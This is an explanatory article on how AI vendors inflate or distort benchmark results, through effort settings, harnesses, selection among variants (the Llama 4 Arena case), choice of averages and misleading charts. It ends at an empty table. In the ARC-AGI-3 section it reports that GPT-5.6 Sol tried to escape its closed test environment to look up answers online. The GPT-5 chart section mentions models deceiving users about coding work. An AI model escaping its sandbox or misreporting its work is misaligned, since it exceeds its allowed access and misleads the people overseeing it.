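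Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra contained the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". OpenAI was right to state the rule, but picking the best of several results biases the score upward. If six effort levels were equally good and chance moved each score by about 2 points, the best of the six would be about 2.5 points too high on average. Forlini writes that the page usually took rivals' scores from published leaderboards, and a leaderboard that tested a rival at only one level would not give it this boost.

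A vendor may report a score from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. OpenAI's page at one point gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, 11.5% on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then told Forlini that this score came from a reasoning level not available to customers, and that it was considering a return to the earlier figure of 5.5%. The higher score had made the new model's lead over Sol look smaller.

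Time and length limits can cut a model off before it answers. Epoch found that one version of gpt-oss needed more than 32,000 tokens per response for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond. Some companies that host the model didn't allow that many. Others returned empty or incomplete answers, and one didn't receive the effort setting correctly, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Scores differed between hosting companies for every open-weight model Epoch tested. A vendor can easily underrate a rival's model by accident this way, particularly soon after its release, when hosting companies are still fixing bugs.

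### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it had funded. No earlier model had scored above about 2%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said during the announcement that the result came from "aggressive" computing settings. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI measured the released model's score at about 10%.

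A gap of 15 points is too large to be due to chance. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing power or a different set of questions. OpenAI seems to have used an early version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch used a later one with 290.

If the later set included all 180 original problems, the new questions could explain at most about 10 of the 15 points. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. The same model under the same conditions would still have solved about 45 of them, and would have scored at least 15.5% on the later set even if it failed every new problem. The new questions probably explain much less than 10 points, unless they were far harder.

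That leaves at least 5 points for the computing budget, the harness and the model itself. The budget was probably the largest cause. OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score for o3, close to Epoch's 10%. But the model had changed too. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December on an earlier reasoning benchmark, said in April that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. Nobody has published a run that changes only one of these factors, so the points can't be divided more exactly.

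The 25% was still a true result that OpenAI could achieve in its own laboratory, and researchers interested in the limits of AI had good reason to care about it. But a customer who expected that score in April would have been disappointed, because no version of o3 on sale matched the test conditions.

### How the harness changed the ARC-AGI-3 scores

The harness matters most when a model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools to reach an answer. Epoch reports that changing only the harness altered results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. The effects on ARC-AGI-3 have been much larger.

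In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI studied Sol's games and, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), blamed the low score on two features of ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

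OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and use compaction, which summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this 38.3% with Opus 5's official 30.2%. The two scores come from different games as well as different harnesses, because the official scores use a separate set of games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. Sol's official score on those was 7.8%, so the public games seem to be easier, at least for Sol.

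ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses and labels them separately. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that each developer designed for its own models, such as retained reasoning and compaction. The results below combine ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra with those in Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and a figure for Fable 5.2 from ARC Prize's *Results*.

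| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize doesn't name the harness behind Fable's 97.7% in its list, but it uses the Provider Adapter score for Gemini 4 Argon there, so Fable's figure almost certainly comes from that harness too. Fable's standard score is also slightly uncertain, since Mowshowitz gave it as 79% in an earlier post.

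GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher on one harness, and Fable 5.2 scores higher on the other by roughly 10 points. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 81.2% would give Astra a 19-point lead. Both scores are genuine, but when the two models use the same type of harness, Astra leads by no more than about 2 points. The models' scores on the Provider Adapter are also very close, so they show that all the models can complete the games but are little help in deciding which is best.

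GPT-6 Astra's best result with the adapter was better than its best result on the Standard harness and cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000. The adapter keeps the model's earlier reasoning, so the model doesn't have to generate it again.

Other developers went further and gave the models programming tools. Four setups produced these scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games:

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
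|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Jeremy Berman's, with a computer on which the model could write programs | 73.7% |
| Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them | 95.4% |

The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 described an experiment by Berman, an independent developer, in *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026). Berman gave the models no code written for ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote 269 programs of its own and scored 96.2%, or 99.3% with two attempts at each game. Sol used about three times as many moves as Opus 5, and in 7 of its 25 sessions it tried to get out of its closed environment and look for answers online. METR had reported similar behavior from Sol in June.

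The Schema result also depends on how its makers handled low-scoring runs. Zeng, Wang and colleagues state in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that they first ran Sol at xhigh, then reran every game that scored below 80, this time at maximum effort, and kept the better score. This rule can raise the total but never lower it. It may have added little here, but nobody can tell how much without the first-run scores. Harness makers also have something to sell or promote. Strands Agents, which offers its own harness, reported 99.95% for Opus 5 and presented this as evidence of how much a model can lose without a harness.

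### The best setup and the common setup

As with chips and databases, buyers mostly need to see each product at its best, and nobody would choose to have a model forget its reasoning after every step. A common harness can also favor one side, as Game Mode did in Intel's processor test. The dispute over Sol was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's interface already offered. Epoch also cites the Chinese developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, between its own interface and the standard one that most testers use.

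But if every developer brings its own harness, the scores depend on the harnesses as well as the models. Epoch warns that customizing a harness for each model can turn into tuning for the benchmark. A developer can also build part of the solution into the harness, and then the model gets credit for a person's idea. ARC Prize argues that a truly general AI ought to manage with a minimal interface. This matters to ARC Prize, which aims to measure progress towards such an AI, but rather less to someone buying a coding assistant.

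François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, proposed a useful standard when responding to OpenAI. He considers settings fair if the developer did not create them for the benchmark and offers them to all its customers. He considers a harness unfair if it was made to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. Chollet admitted that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but accepted this if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. By his standard, OpenAI's two settings for ARC-AGI-3 were fair.

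Chollet's rule still allows one side to spend more, so a fair comparison also needs either an equal budget or a chart of score against cost. OpenAI published such charts for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, they mostly showed Anthropic's best models reaching similar top scores at a much higher price. He also thought OpenAI had selected the charts to look as favorable as possible, which a vendor can do even in this format because it still chooses the tests.

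For most purchases, each model's best setup is more relevant, provided that the customer can buy it and every rival gets the same opportunity. The common setup better shows which model copes with an unfamiliar system, and a company that plans to put several models into its own software should give it more weight. A claim that one model is simply better than another needs support from both setups, which neither Astra nor Fable had on ARC-AGI-3 in November.

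### What a report must disclose

A reader needs enough detail to reproduce the score and to see where the products were treated differently. For each product, the report should give:

- the exact model version and effort setting, and whether customers can buy that combination
- the prompt, including any examples, and the tools the model could use
- the number of attempts per question, and whether the score is an average, a majority vote or the best result
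- the limits on time, tokens and cost, and what happened when the model reached them
- the harness and its version, who wrote it, and whether they developed it on the same benchmark
- the exact question set, with the number of questions attempted
- the number of empty, unreadable or failed responses, and how the tester scored them
- the company that hosted the model, if it wasn't the developer

Developers often leave out even basic details of their tests. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document for GPT-6 Astra barely described the company's internal test for false statements and didn't give even the number of questions.

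The models' full responses are more useful than any description of the settings, because another tester can rescore them under different rules without paying to run the models again. A vendor may have to withhold the responses to keep the questions secret, but it can still publish how many responses failed. A high count for one product may mean its setup is broken.

A vendor that uses a special setup for its own product should also test that product under the conditions used for the rival's score. Both results should appear in the launch table, not only in a technical report, where Google put them for Gemini Ultra.

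## Choosing which version and which score to publish

A vendor usually has more results than it can fit in its launch table. It may have tested several prototypes, repeated a test or tried different settings, as OpenAI did with the effort levels of GPT-6 Astra. Publishing only the highest score creates a selection effect. The vendor may also publish the score of a prototype that customers never receive.

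### The best of several equal scores

Suppose a vendor has N versions of a product that are all equally good. Chance moves each measured score up or down, so the highest score most likely belongs to a version that got lucky. With two versions, the scores differ by 1.13 standard errors on average, so the higher one lies half of that, or 0.56 standard errors, above the true value. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected excess for any N, in standard errors, is

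N × ∫ x × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N − 1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of the curve that lies below x. Φ(x)^(N − 1) is the chance that all the other scores fall below x, and the factor N is there because any of the versions can come first. The last column below applies the result to a test with a standard error of 5 points, such as 100 tasks of which the product passes about half.

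| Versions tried | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess with a standard error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 points |

Unlike majority voting, this raises the score without improving any answers. Most of the bias comes from the first few tries, and going from 10 versions to 50 adds only 0.7 standard errors. The last column is a worst case for AI benchmarks. Versions of one model that answer the same 100 questions tend to do well on the same ones, so their scores tend to rise and fall together and the vendor gains less by choosing among them.

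A vendor can remove the bias by testing the winner again on new questions and publishing only the new score. The winner will lose the part of its lead that came from luck and keep any part that came from being better. If the versions were equally good, the whole lead will disappear. Much of the dispute over Chatbot Arena was about whether the critics had measured equally good versions or versions that really differed in quality.

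### How the Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and is now simply called Arena. Users vote between two answers to their own question without knowing which models wrote them. Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favor a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives every model a rating R, so that the chance of model A beating model B is

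1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

and it picks the ratings that best fit all the votes. With equal ratings, each model has a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

If a model faces opponents of about its own strength, the standard error of its rating after n votes is about 347/√n, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. Each anonymous version collects its own votes, so the random errors in their ratings are largely independent and the table above applies fairly well.

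### Llama 4 and the experimental version

When Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, its launch post said the larger one, Maverick, offered the best performance for its cost. As evidence, Meta cited a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that people could download. The score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Researchers then noticed in Meta's documentation that the company had optimized the experimental version "for conversationality".

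The Arena soon tested the released version too, and it ranked 32nd, The Decoder reported on April 12. Many models near each other on the list had almost the same score, so the 30-place drop overstates the difference in scores. The experimental version fell from second to fifth when the Arena applied style control, which adjusts for features such as answer length and formatting, so presentation explains some of its success with voters. On a separate index of benchmark results, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time. The two lists contain different models and measure different things, but neither puts the released Maverick near second place.

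The Arena's rules did not forbid custom versions, and Meta had labeled its entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". But Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta did not say that the result didn't apply to the free model. The Arena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the votes for public review, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

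Meta's wording was literally true, since it called the version experimental. But Meta used the score to support a claim about performance for the price, and nobody could buy the version that earned it. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that this made the score "completely worthless to me."

A rumor also spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. VentureBeat reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, called this "simply not true" and blamed uneven quality on companies and services that still had to adjust their software to run the model. That may well explain some of the complaints, because faulty hosting often lowers the scores of new open-weight models. But he did not address Meta's use of a separate version for the Arena, which the company had already disclosed.

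In January 2026 Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group.

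LeCun's statement doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, since a team can enter different models in different tests without training any of them on the questions. LeCun was also not an ideal witness because, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had hardly been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama and was leaving to start a company built on a competing approach. His statement is good evidence that senior people at Meta regarded the results as misleading, but it doesn't identify which scores came from which model. The Arena entry remains the only substitution that public documents confirm.

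The episode damaged Meta's credibility for at least a year. When the company launched its next model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reminded readers that Meta had manipulated benchmark results before. It wrote that the new model seemed to make Meta competitive again if independent experts could confirm the scores.

### The 27 private variants

A few weeks after the Llama 4 launch, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which drew on about 2 million Arena votes on 243 models. Because the public records left out unreleased models, the researchers looked for them by sampling about 150 matchups a day between January and March 2025 and prompting the models to name their developer. Based on the replies, the main leaderboard had 27 unreleased models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, while most other developers had one or two. Meta had another 16 on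 the leaderboard for models that process images.

An AI model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Two Nvidia models in the sample answered that they were a kind of Llama, because Nvidia had built them on Meta's model, and several of the Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta were identified from four or fewer answers each. Another 14 models never named a developer in their answers, so the true number could also be higher. The Arena later disputed six claims in the paper, but not this count. The sample also covers the run-up to a major Meta launch, so it shows little about how many variants Meta tests in an ordinary quarter.

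The scores of the 27 variants are not public, so nobody outside Meta and the Arena can tell whether the experimental Maverick scored highest, or by how much.

The researchers therefore tried the method themselves with models from Cohere, the AI company where several of them worked. They entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

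The paper also simulates the gain from testing many variants, but its figures are inconsistent. The main text and an appendix give a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, while a summary at the start of one chapter gives about 100 points from only 10. Dividing each gain by the matching factor in the first table gives the standard deviation that the variants' scores would need, which is about 27 points for the smaller gain and about 65 for the larger. The 50-point figure is more plausible, and it appears to be the corrected one, because the Arena had criticized an earlier chart that showed 100 points from 20 variants. The abstract of the later conference version gives no simulated gain.

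### What the two sides measured

The Arena ran its own simulation of 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each and found a much smaller gain of about 11 points, which would shrink to zero as new users voted on the released model.

The Arena's simulation used identical models. With 3,000 votes the standard error is 6.3 points, so by the table above, the best of 50 identical copies should score 2.25 × 6.3 = 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues calculated 17.7 points for the same case, using an approximation that is about a quarter too high for 50 copies. The critics' and the Arena's estimates for identical models therefore differed by only a few points.

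They disagreed about models that really differ. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in an example from the paper's appendix. Both skill and chance affect the measured ratings, so their variances add to 20² + 6.3² = 440. The standard deviation of the measured ratings is therefore 21 points, and the best of 50 variants will score about 2.25 × 21 = 47 points above the average. Chance accounts for 40 of the 440, or 9% of the variance, and for the same share of the 47 points.

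| Best of 50 variants, 3,000 votes each | Identical copies | Variants with a standard deviation of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Measured lead over the average variant | 14 points | 47 points |
| Part due to chance | 14 points | 4 points |
| Part due to a real difference | 0 points | 43 points |

Both numbers could therefore be correct. The Arena had measured how much a developer gains from luck by choosing the highest score. Most of the larger gain that the critics reported came from finding a variant that voters really prefer, and new votes won't remove that. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls the whole gain "bias", which is misleading for the 43 points, because the chosen variant would win about as often as its rating predicts.

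The Arena made this argument itself in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note about the earlier chart: "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job!" Similarly, a car maker that builds 50 engines and sells the most powerful one has not deceived anyone about that engine's power. The comparison holds only if the company releases the version it tested, and Meta released a different version of Maverick.

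Even when the developer releases the winning variant, the 43 points measure how much Arena voters like it. Willison notes that these voters tend to favor bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. A developer that picks the best of 50 variants by their votes will partly select for these traits, whether or not they help anyone at work. This selection is a form of benchmark-specific tuning, even though the developer doesn't change any of the variants. To see whether customers benefit, a tester would have to compare the chosen variant with the rejected ones on a different benchmark. No developer has published such a comparison for its Arena variants.

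Private testing also gives developers training material. Cohere collected 5.9% of the Arena's prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. The researchers trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose by up to 112% in relative terms, but it improved little on other tasks.

### Which objections succeed

The Arena was right about the 100-point chart. The chart plotted the highest of several random draws from a bell curve, and the researchers had chosen the width of that curve, which determined the result. The revised paper simulates actual votes and applies the Bradley-Terry method. But its 50-point gain still depends on how much the variants differ, and the only real evidence on that is a single pair of Cohere models.

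The Arena also objected that the error ranges of the two identical copies overlapped. They did, since each range was roughly 21 points either way (the Arena gives the lower score as 1054, not 1052). If these are the usual 95% ranges, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But this supports the critics' argument, because ordinary noise was enough to move the same model past four competitors, and a developer that can see both scores and keep one will tend to keep the higher one.

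The error ranges of the two larger models also overlapped slightly, but the 38-point gap between the models is about 2.2 times its standard error. They probably did differ, although a single pair can't show by how much.

Each side was partly right about whether private testing was an unstated policy. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the Arena, had published rules that let developers test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. The rules did not mention testing dozens of variants at once. In its reply, the Arena promised to state explicitly that all developers could test several variants.

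The claim of favoritism is harder to settle, because the evidence fits deliberate preference about as well as it fits some developers not knowing that they could test models privately. The Arena said that any developer could enter as many variants as its system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere entered at least some of these for the study itself, and the researchers found no private models from academic labs.

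The Arena also had a fair point about the 112% gain, which was measured on ArenaHard, a test with only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The conference abstract now names ArenaHard, while an earlier version referred to the "arena distribution".

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of their frustration with how rarely the Arena showed one of Cohere's models. This interest may have influenced which problems they looked for and how sharply they described them, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of picking the highest score, which anyone can check. The Arena also had an interest, because it needs developers to supply models and the public to trust its rankings.

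The Arena first responded publicly that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Willison objected that this does not address the main point. The rule stops a developer from attaching the best score to a different model, but the developer can still see all the scores before deciding which model to release.

### The Arena's current policy

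The Arena has since closed the loophole that Meta used. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the leaderboard lists only generally available models. A developer can get a score up to two weeks before the public release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

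Developers may still test several variants privately, subject to the system's capacity, and withdraw any of them. If a developer releases a model after testing it anonymously, the Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. This goes further than the 2025 plan, which would have applied the label only when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. However, the plan required 2,000 fresh votes, while the current policy requires only "enough". The policy also doesn't specify whether earlier votes still count. If they do, adding 3,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would only halve the bias due to chance.

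A rating needs at least 1,000 votes to be stable, though the Arena usually collects more. With 1,000 votes, the best of 50 identical copies of a model would score about 25 points too high, compared with 14 points after 3,000 votes, so the preliminary label is worth taking seriously.

The April 30, 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) for tests of public models. The current version no longer includes that permission. A system prompt can change the tone and length of every answer, so the tested model could have answered differently from the one customers used, even if the underlying software was identical.

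Neither version requires developers to publish how many variants they tried or what the others scored. Willison had asked for this in 2025, as a footnote to each top score. The Arena already has these numbers and could easily add them. Developers would probably dislike that, because the scores of rejected variants might reveal something about unreleased products. But the number of variants alone would reveal very little, and readers could use it to estimate the selection effect.

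### How to check the version and the number of tries

Readers can check whether the vendor tested the product it sells by comparing the full name beside the score with the name in the shop, the price list or the download page. Warning signs include a footnote with words such as "experimental", "preview" or "chat-optimized", and a long gap between the test and the release, as with OpenAI's o3. An independent score for the released version is better evidence than any assurance from the vendor.

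The scores in a table may also come from more than one product. LeCun's remark about different models for different benchmarks describes such a table. Every number in it may be correct, but no customer can get all those scores from one product. A vendor can create the same problem with settings, for example by reporting a fast mode's speed next to a slow mode's accuracy. The vendor can easily avoid this by choosing one version and one setting before the final tests and naming both at the top of the column.

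Vendors seldom disclose how many versions they tested on a benchmark or how many times they ran each one, so a buyer about to spend a lot should ask. If the vendor won't answer, the buyer can roughly estimate the risk from the first table. A lead of 1.5 standard errors is what the top-scoring of ten equally good versions would show by luck alone. A lead of five standard errors is far too large for that, but the vendor could still have got it by selecting versions with real advantages that matter only on the test.

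To make a fair comparison, a vendor can use one set of questions to choose a version of its product and a separate set to score it. It should then publish the second score, even if it is lower. Similarly, a voting site can discard the votes from private testing and count only those cast after the release. The vendor should also give the rival as many tries as its own product, or report the average score for both.

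## Averaging, charting and revising the results

After a vendor has settled on its scores, it still has to average them, chart them and decide what to do about mistakes it finds later. These steps require no new measurements, but the choice of average alone can change which product ranks first.

### Five ways to average four numbers

*How Not to Lie with Statistics* (Philip Fleming and John Wallace, 1986) recommends the geometric mean for results divided by those of a reference machine. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) disagrees and gives an example of two programs with the same amount of arithmetic. Computer A takes 1 second on the first program and 1,000 seconds on the second, while Computer B takes 10 seconds and 100 seconds.

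A tester who uses system A as the reference divides system B's times by A's. If B takes 10 times as long as A on one program and 0.1 times as long on another, the ratios average 5.05, so A looks about five times as fast. If the tester uses B as the reference instead, A's ratios are 0.1 and 10, which also average 5.05, so B looks about five times as fast.

| Method | Computer A | Computer B | Apparent winner |
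|---|---|---|---|
| Average time relative to A | 1 | 5.05 | A, by 5 times |
| Average time relative to B | 5.05 | 1 | B, by 5 times |
| Geometric mean of the times | 31.6 seconds | 31.6 seconds | Neither |
| Total time | 1,001 seconds | 110 seconds | B, by 9 times |
| Average speed, in millions of operations per second | 50.05 | 5.5 | A, by 9 times |

The averages disagree because each suits a different customer. Total time suits someone who runs both programs equally often. Averaging times relative to A suits someone whose two programs would take equal time on A, which means running the first program 1,000 times for every run of the second. A would need 2,000 seconds for that work and B would need 10,100. Averaging times relative to B suits someone whose programs would take equal time on B, which means running the first only 10 times for every run of the second. B would need 200 seconds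 for that work and A would need 1,010. The computers tie at 100 runs of the first program to one of the second, so a buyer who knows roughly how often each program will run can choose between them without any average.

Average speed is the hardest of these to defend. It measures the arithmetic done when each program runs for the same amount of time, so A scores well for its speed on the first program even though it barely starts the second. Smith included a third computer that ran each program in 20 seconds. It finished both programs in a twenty-fifth of A's time, but its average speed was only a tenth of A's.

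The geometric mean gives the same comparison whichever machine is the reference, as Fleming and Wallace wanted, so a vendor can't improve its result by choosing a convenient one. Smith replied that it is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it isn't proportional to the time any fixed set of work takes. Suppose B's maker cuts the first program's running time from 10 seconds to 1. A customer who runs both programs once saves 9 seconds out of 110, but the geometric mean makes B look more than three times as fast as before.

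Defenders of the geometric mean, including SPEC's John Mashey, treat the benchmark programs as a sample of everything customers might run. Nobody knows the right mix of programs for all those customers, and the geometric mean estimates how many times faster a typical program will be. That is sensible for a published score with thousands of different readers. But Smith was right that total time is the better guide for a buyer who knows what programs they will run. Fleming and Wallace had also accepted adding weighted times when the total is what matters, so the two sides were closer than Smith's wording suggests.

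The choice of average matters little when a product's results are all similar. If a computer manages 1 million operations per second on one program and 2 million on another, the arithmetic mean is 1.5 million and the geometric mean is 1.41 million. If the second figure is 1,000 million, the means are 500.5 million and 31.6 million. The overall speed based on total time is then just under 2 million, since even an infinitely fast second program would only halve the time. One extreme result can therefore dominate a composite score, as matrix300 did in SPEC's first suite.

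### Percentages, ratios and counted wins

AI benchmark scores usually run from 0% to 100%, so they can't differ as widely as running times, but the choice of how to summarize them can still change which model comes first. Suppose model X scores 98%, 97% and 30% on three tests, and model Y scores 99%, 98% and 25%. X has the higher average, by 75% to 74%, but Y wins two of the three tests. X's vendor could truthfully advertise the best overall score, and Y's vendor could truthfully advertise the most wins. X's average is higher because of its five-point lead on the third test, while a count of wins ignores the size of each lead.

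A vendor can also choose whether to report a gap between scores as a ratio or a difference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* described the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as three times as high as that of the next-best model. The official score was 30.2%, so the lead was about 20 points. On CursorBench, a coding test, Opus 5 trailed the more expensive Fable 5, and the same page described its score as within 0.5% of Fable's best. Both statements are fair, but a ratio makes a lead look large when the scores are low.

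### Bars that don't match their labels

A bar chart shows a number as a length, so a bar for 80 should be twice as tall as a bar for 40. An axis that starts above zero breaks this proportion. Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 is 1.15 times GPT-6 Astra's 42.8%, but on an axis starting at 40%, Fable's bar would be 3.25 times as tall. A small difference can be important, such as the one between 98% and 99% when mistakes are serious. Charting the error rates, 2% and 1%, would make that difference easy to see on an axis that starts at zero.

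Bars can also be out of proportion on a complete axis. Fung (2026), in *Directionally correct bars*, checked a chart of famous company takeovers by comparing the ratio of two bars with the ratio of their numbers. The bar for Facebook's purchase of Instagram should have been ten times as tall as the bar for Disney's purchase of Marvel, but it was not quite nine times as tall. Fung then checked whether only the colored upper parts of the bars were to scale, and they didn't match either. The chart put the two deals in the right order but understated the gap between them.

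Two charts from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 gave the taller bar to the lower number. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored 52.8% without extended reasoning and the older o3 scored 69.1%, but GPT-5 had the taller bar, as EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025) describes. The other chart showed how often models deceived users about coding work. GPT-5's rate was 50%, but its bar was shorter than the one for o3's 47.4%.

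OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the errors "a mega chart screwup", according to Futurism's *Off the Charts*, and the company corrected both charts. The corrected deception rate was 16.5%, which PC Gamer found consistent with the height of the original bar. The wrong bar in one chart had flattered GPT-5, but the wrong label in the other had tripled the model's reported deception rate. Carelessness is the likelier explanation for both errors, since the second made OpenAI's own model look worse.

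OpenAI's omission of 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified mattered more for the comparison with rivals than the chart's incorrect bars. PC Gamer noticed that OpenAI had added a disclaimer to the corrected chart saying it had used only 477 tasks, as it had for o3. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 scored 74.9% on those tasks, just ahead of the 74.5% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.1. Depending on the missing 23, GPT-5's score on the full set would have been anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, so the corrected chart did not settle which model was ahead.

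Chance adds to the doubt, since the standard error on 500 tasks is about 2 points at that level. A chart can show this with error bars, which mark the likely range around each score. EvalEval Coalition mentions a complaint that the same week's launches lacked them. Error bars need a label saying what range they show, because bars of one standard error in each direction are about half as long as bars showing a 95% range. A vendor that uses the shorter bars without explaining them will make its scores look more precise than they are.

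### Where the axis ends

Some charts plot performance against power or cost instead of using bars. They can be more informative because they show how much more power or money each gain requires, but the vendor decides where the axis and each line stop.

In March 2022 Apple introduced the M1 Ultra, a computer chip with built-in graphics, and plotted graphics performance against power consumption for the chip and Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3090 graphics card. Apple claimed that its chip was faster than the best separate graphics card while using 200 fewer watts. Apple's line for the 3090 stopped at about 320 watts, but Nvidia rated the card at 350. When The Verge tested both, the 3090 scored about twice as high on a Geekbench graphics test.

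The choice of tests probably explains more of the twofold gap than the missing 30 watts, which can hardly account for it. Apple said in its footnote only that it had used selected industry-standard benchmarks. The M1 Ultra did use much less power, so the chart was better evidence for Apple's claim about efficiency than for its claim about speed.

Anthropic's launch of Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30, 2026 led to a dispute over a revised chart. The original plotted score against cost on BrowseComp, a test of web research, for Sonnet 5 and two other Anthropic models. The developer Schmalbach reported in *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad* that its cost axis ended at about $10 and that it showed Sonnet behind the more expensive Opus 4.8. Anthropic then replaced it with a chart whose cost axis went up to $50. The corrected figures put Sonnet roughly level with Opus,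 according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026).

In a dated note on the launch page, Anthropic said it replaced the first chart because it had used a simpler method than the company's usual one for such tests and had underestimated Sonnet 5. The new chart used the method in the model's technical document, with a budget of 10 million tokens per task, compaction of long histories and a way to call tools from code. This reason is plausible, but the change also shifted the focus from how well Sonnet performs at low cost to the best it can do. The Decoder asked whether Sonnet is still the better deal if it uses more tokens to finish the job.

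Schmalbach wanted Anthropic to show the old and new charts side by side, with the data for both. That would have been better than the note alone, which gives the reason for the change but not its size.

### OpenAI's changing scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, withdrew it and put it back online later that afternoon. Forlini compared copies of the page that an internet archive had saved and found that some scores had changed in between. Some changed again by the next day:

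| Score | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | Copies from about 5:20 p.m. | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
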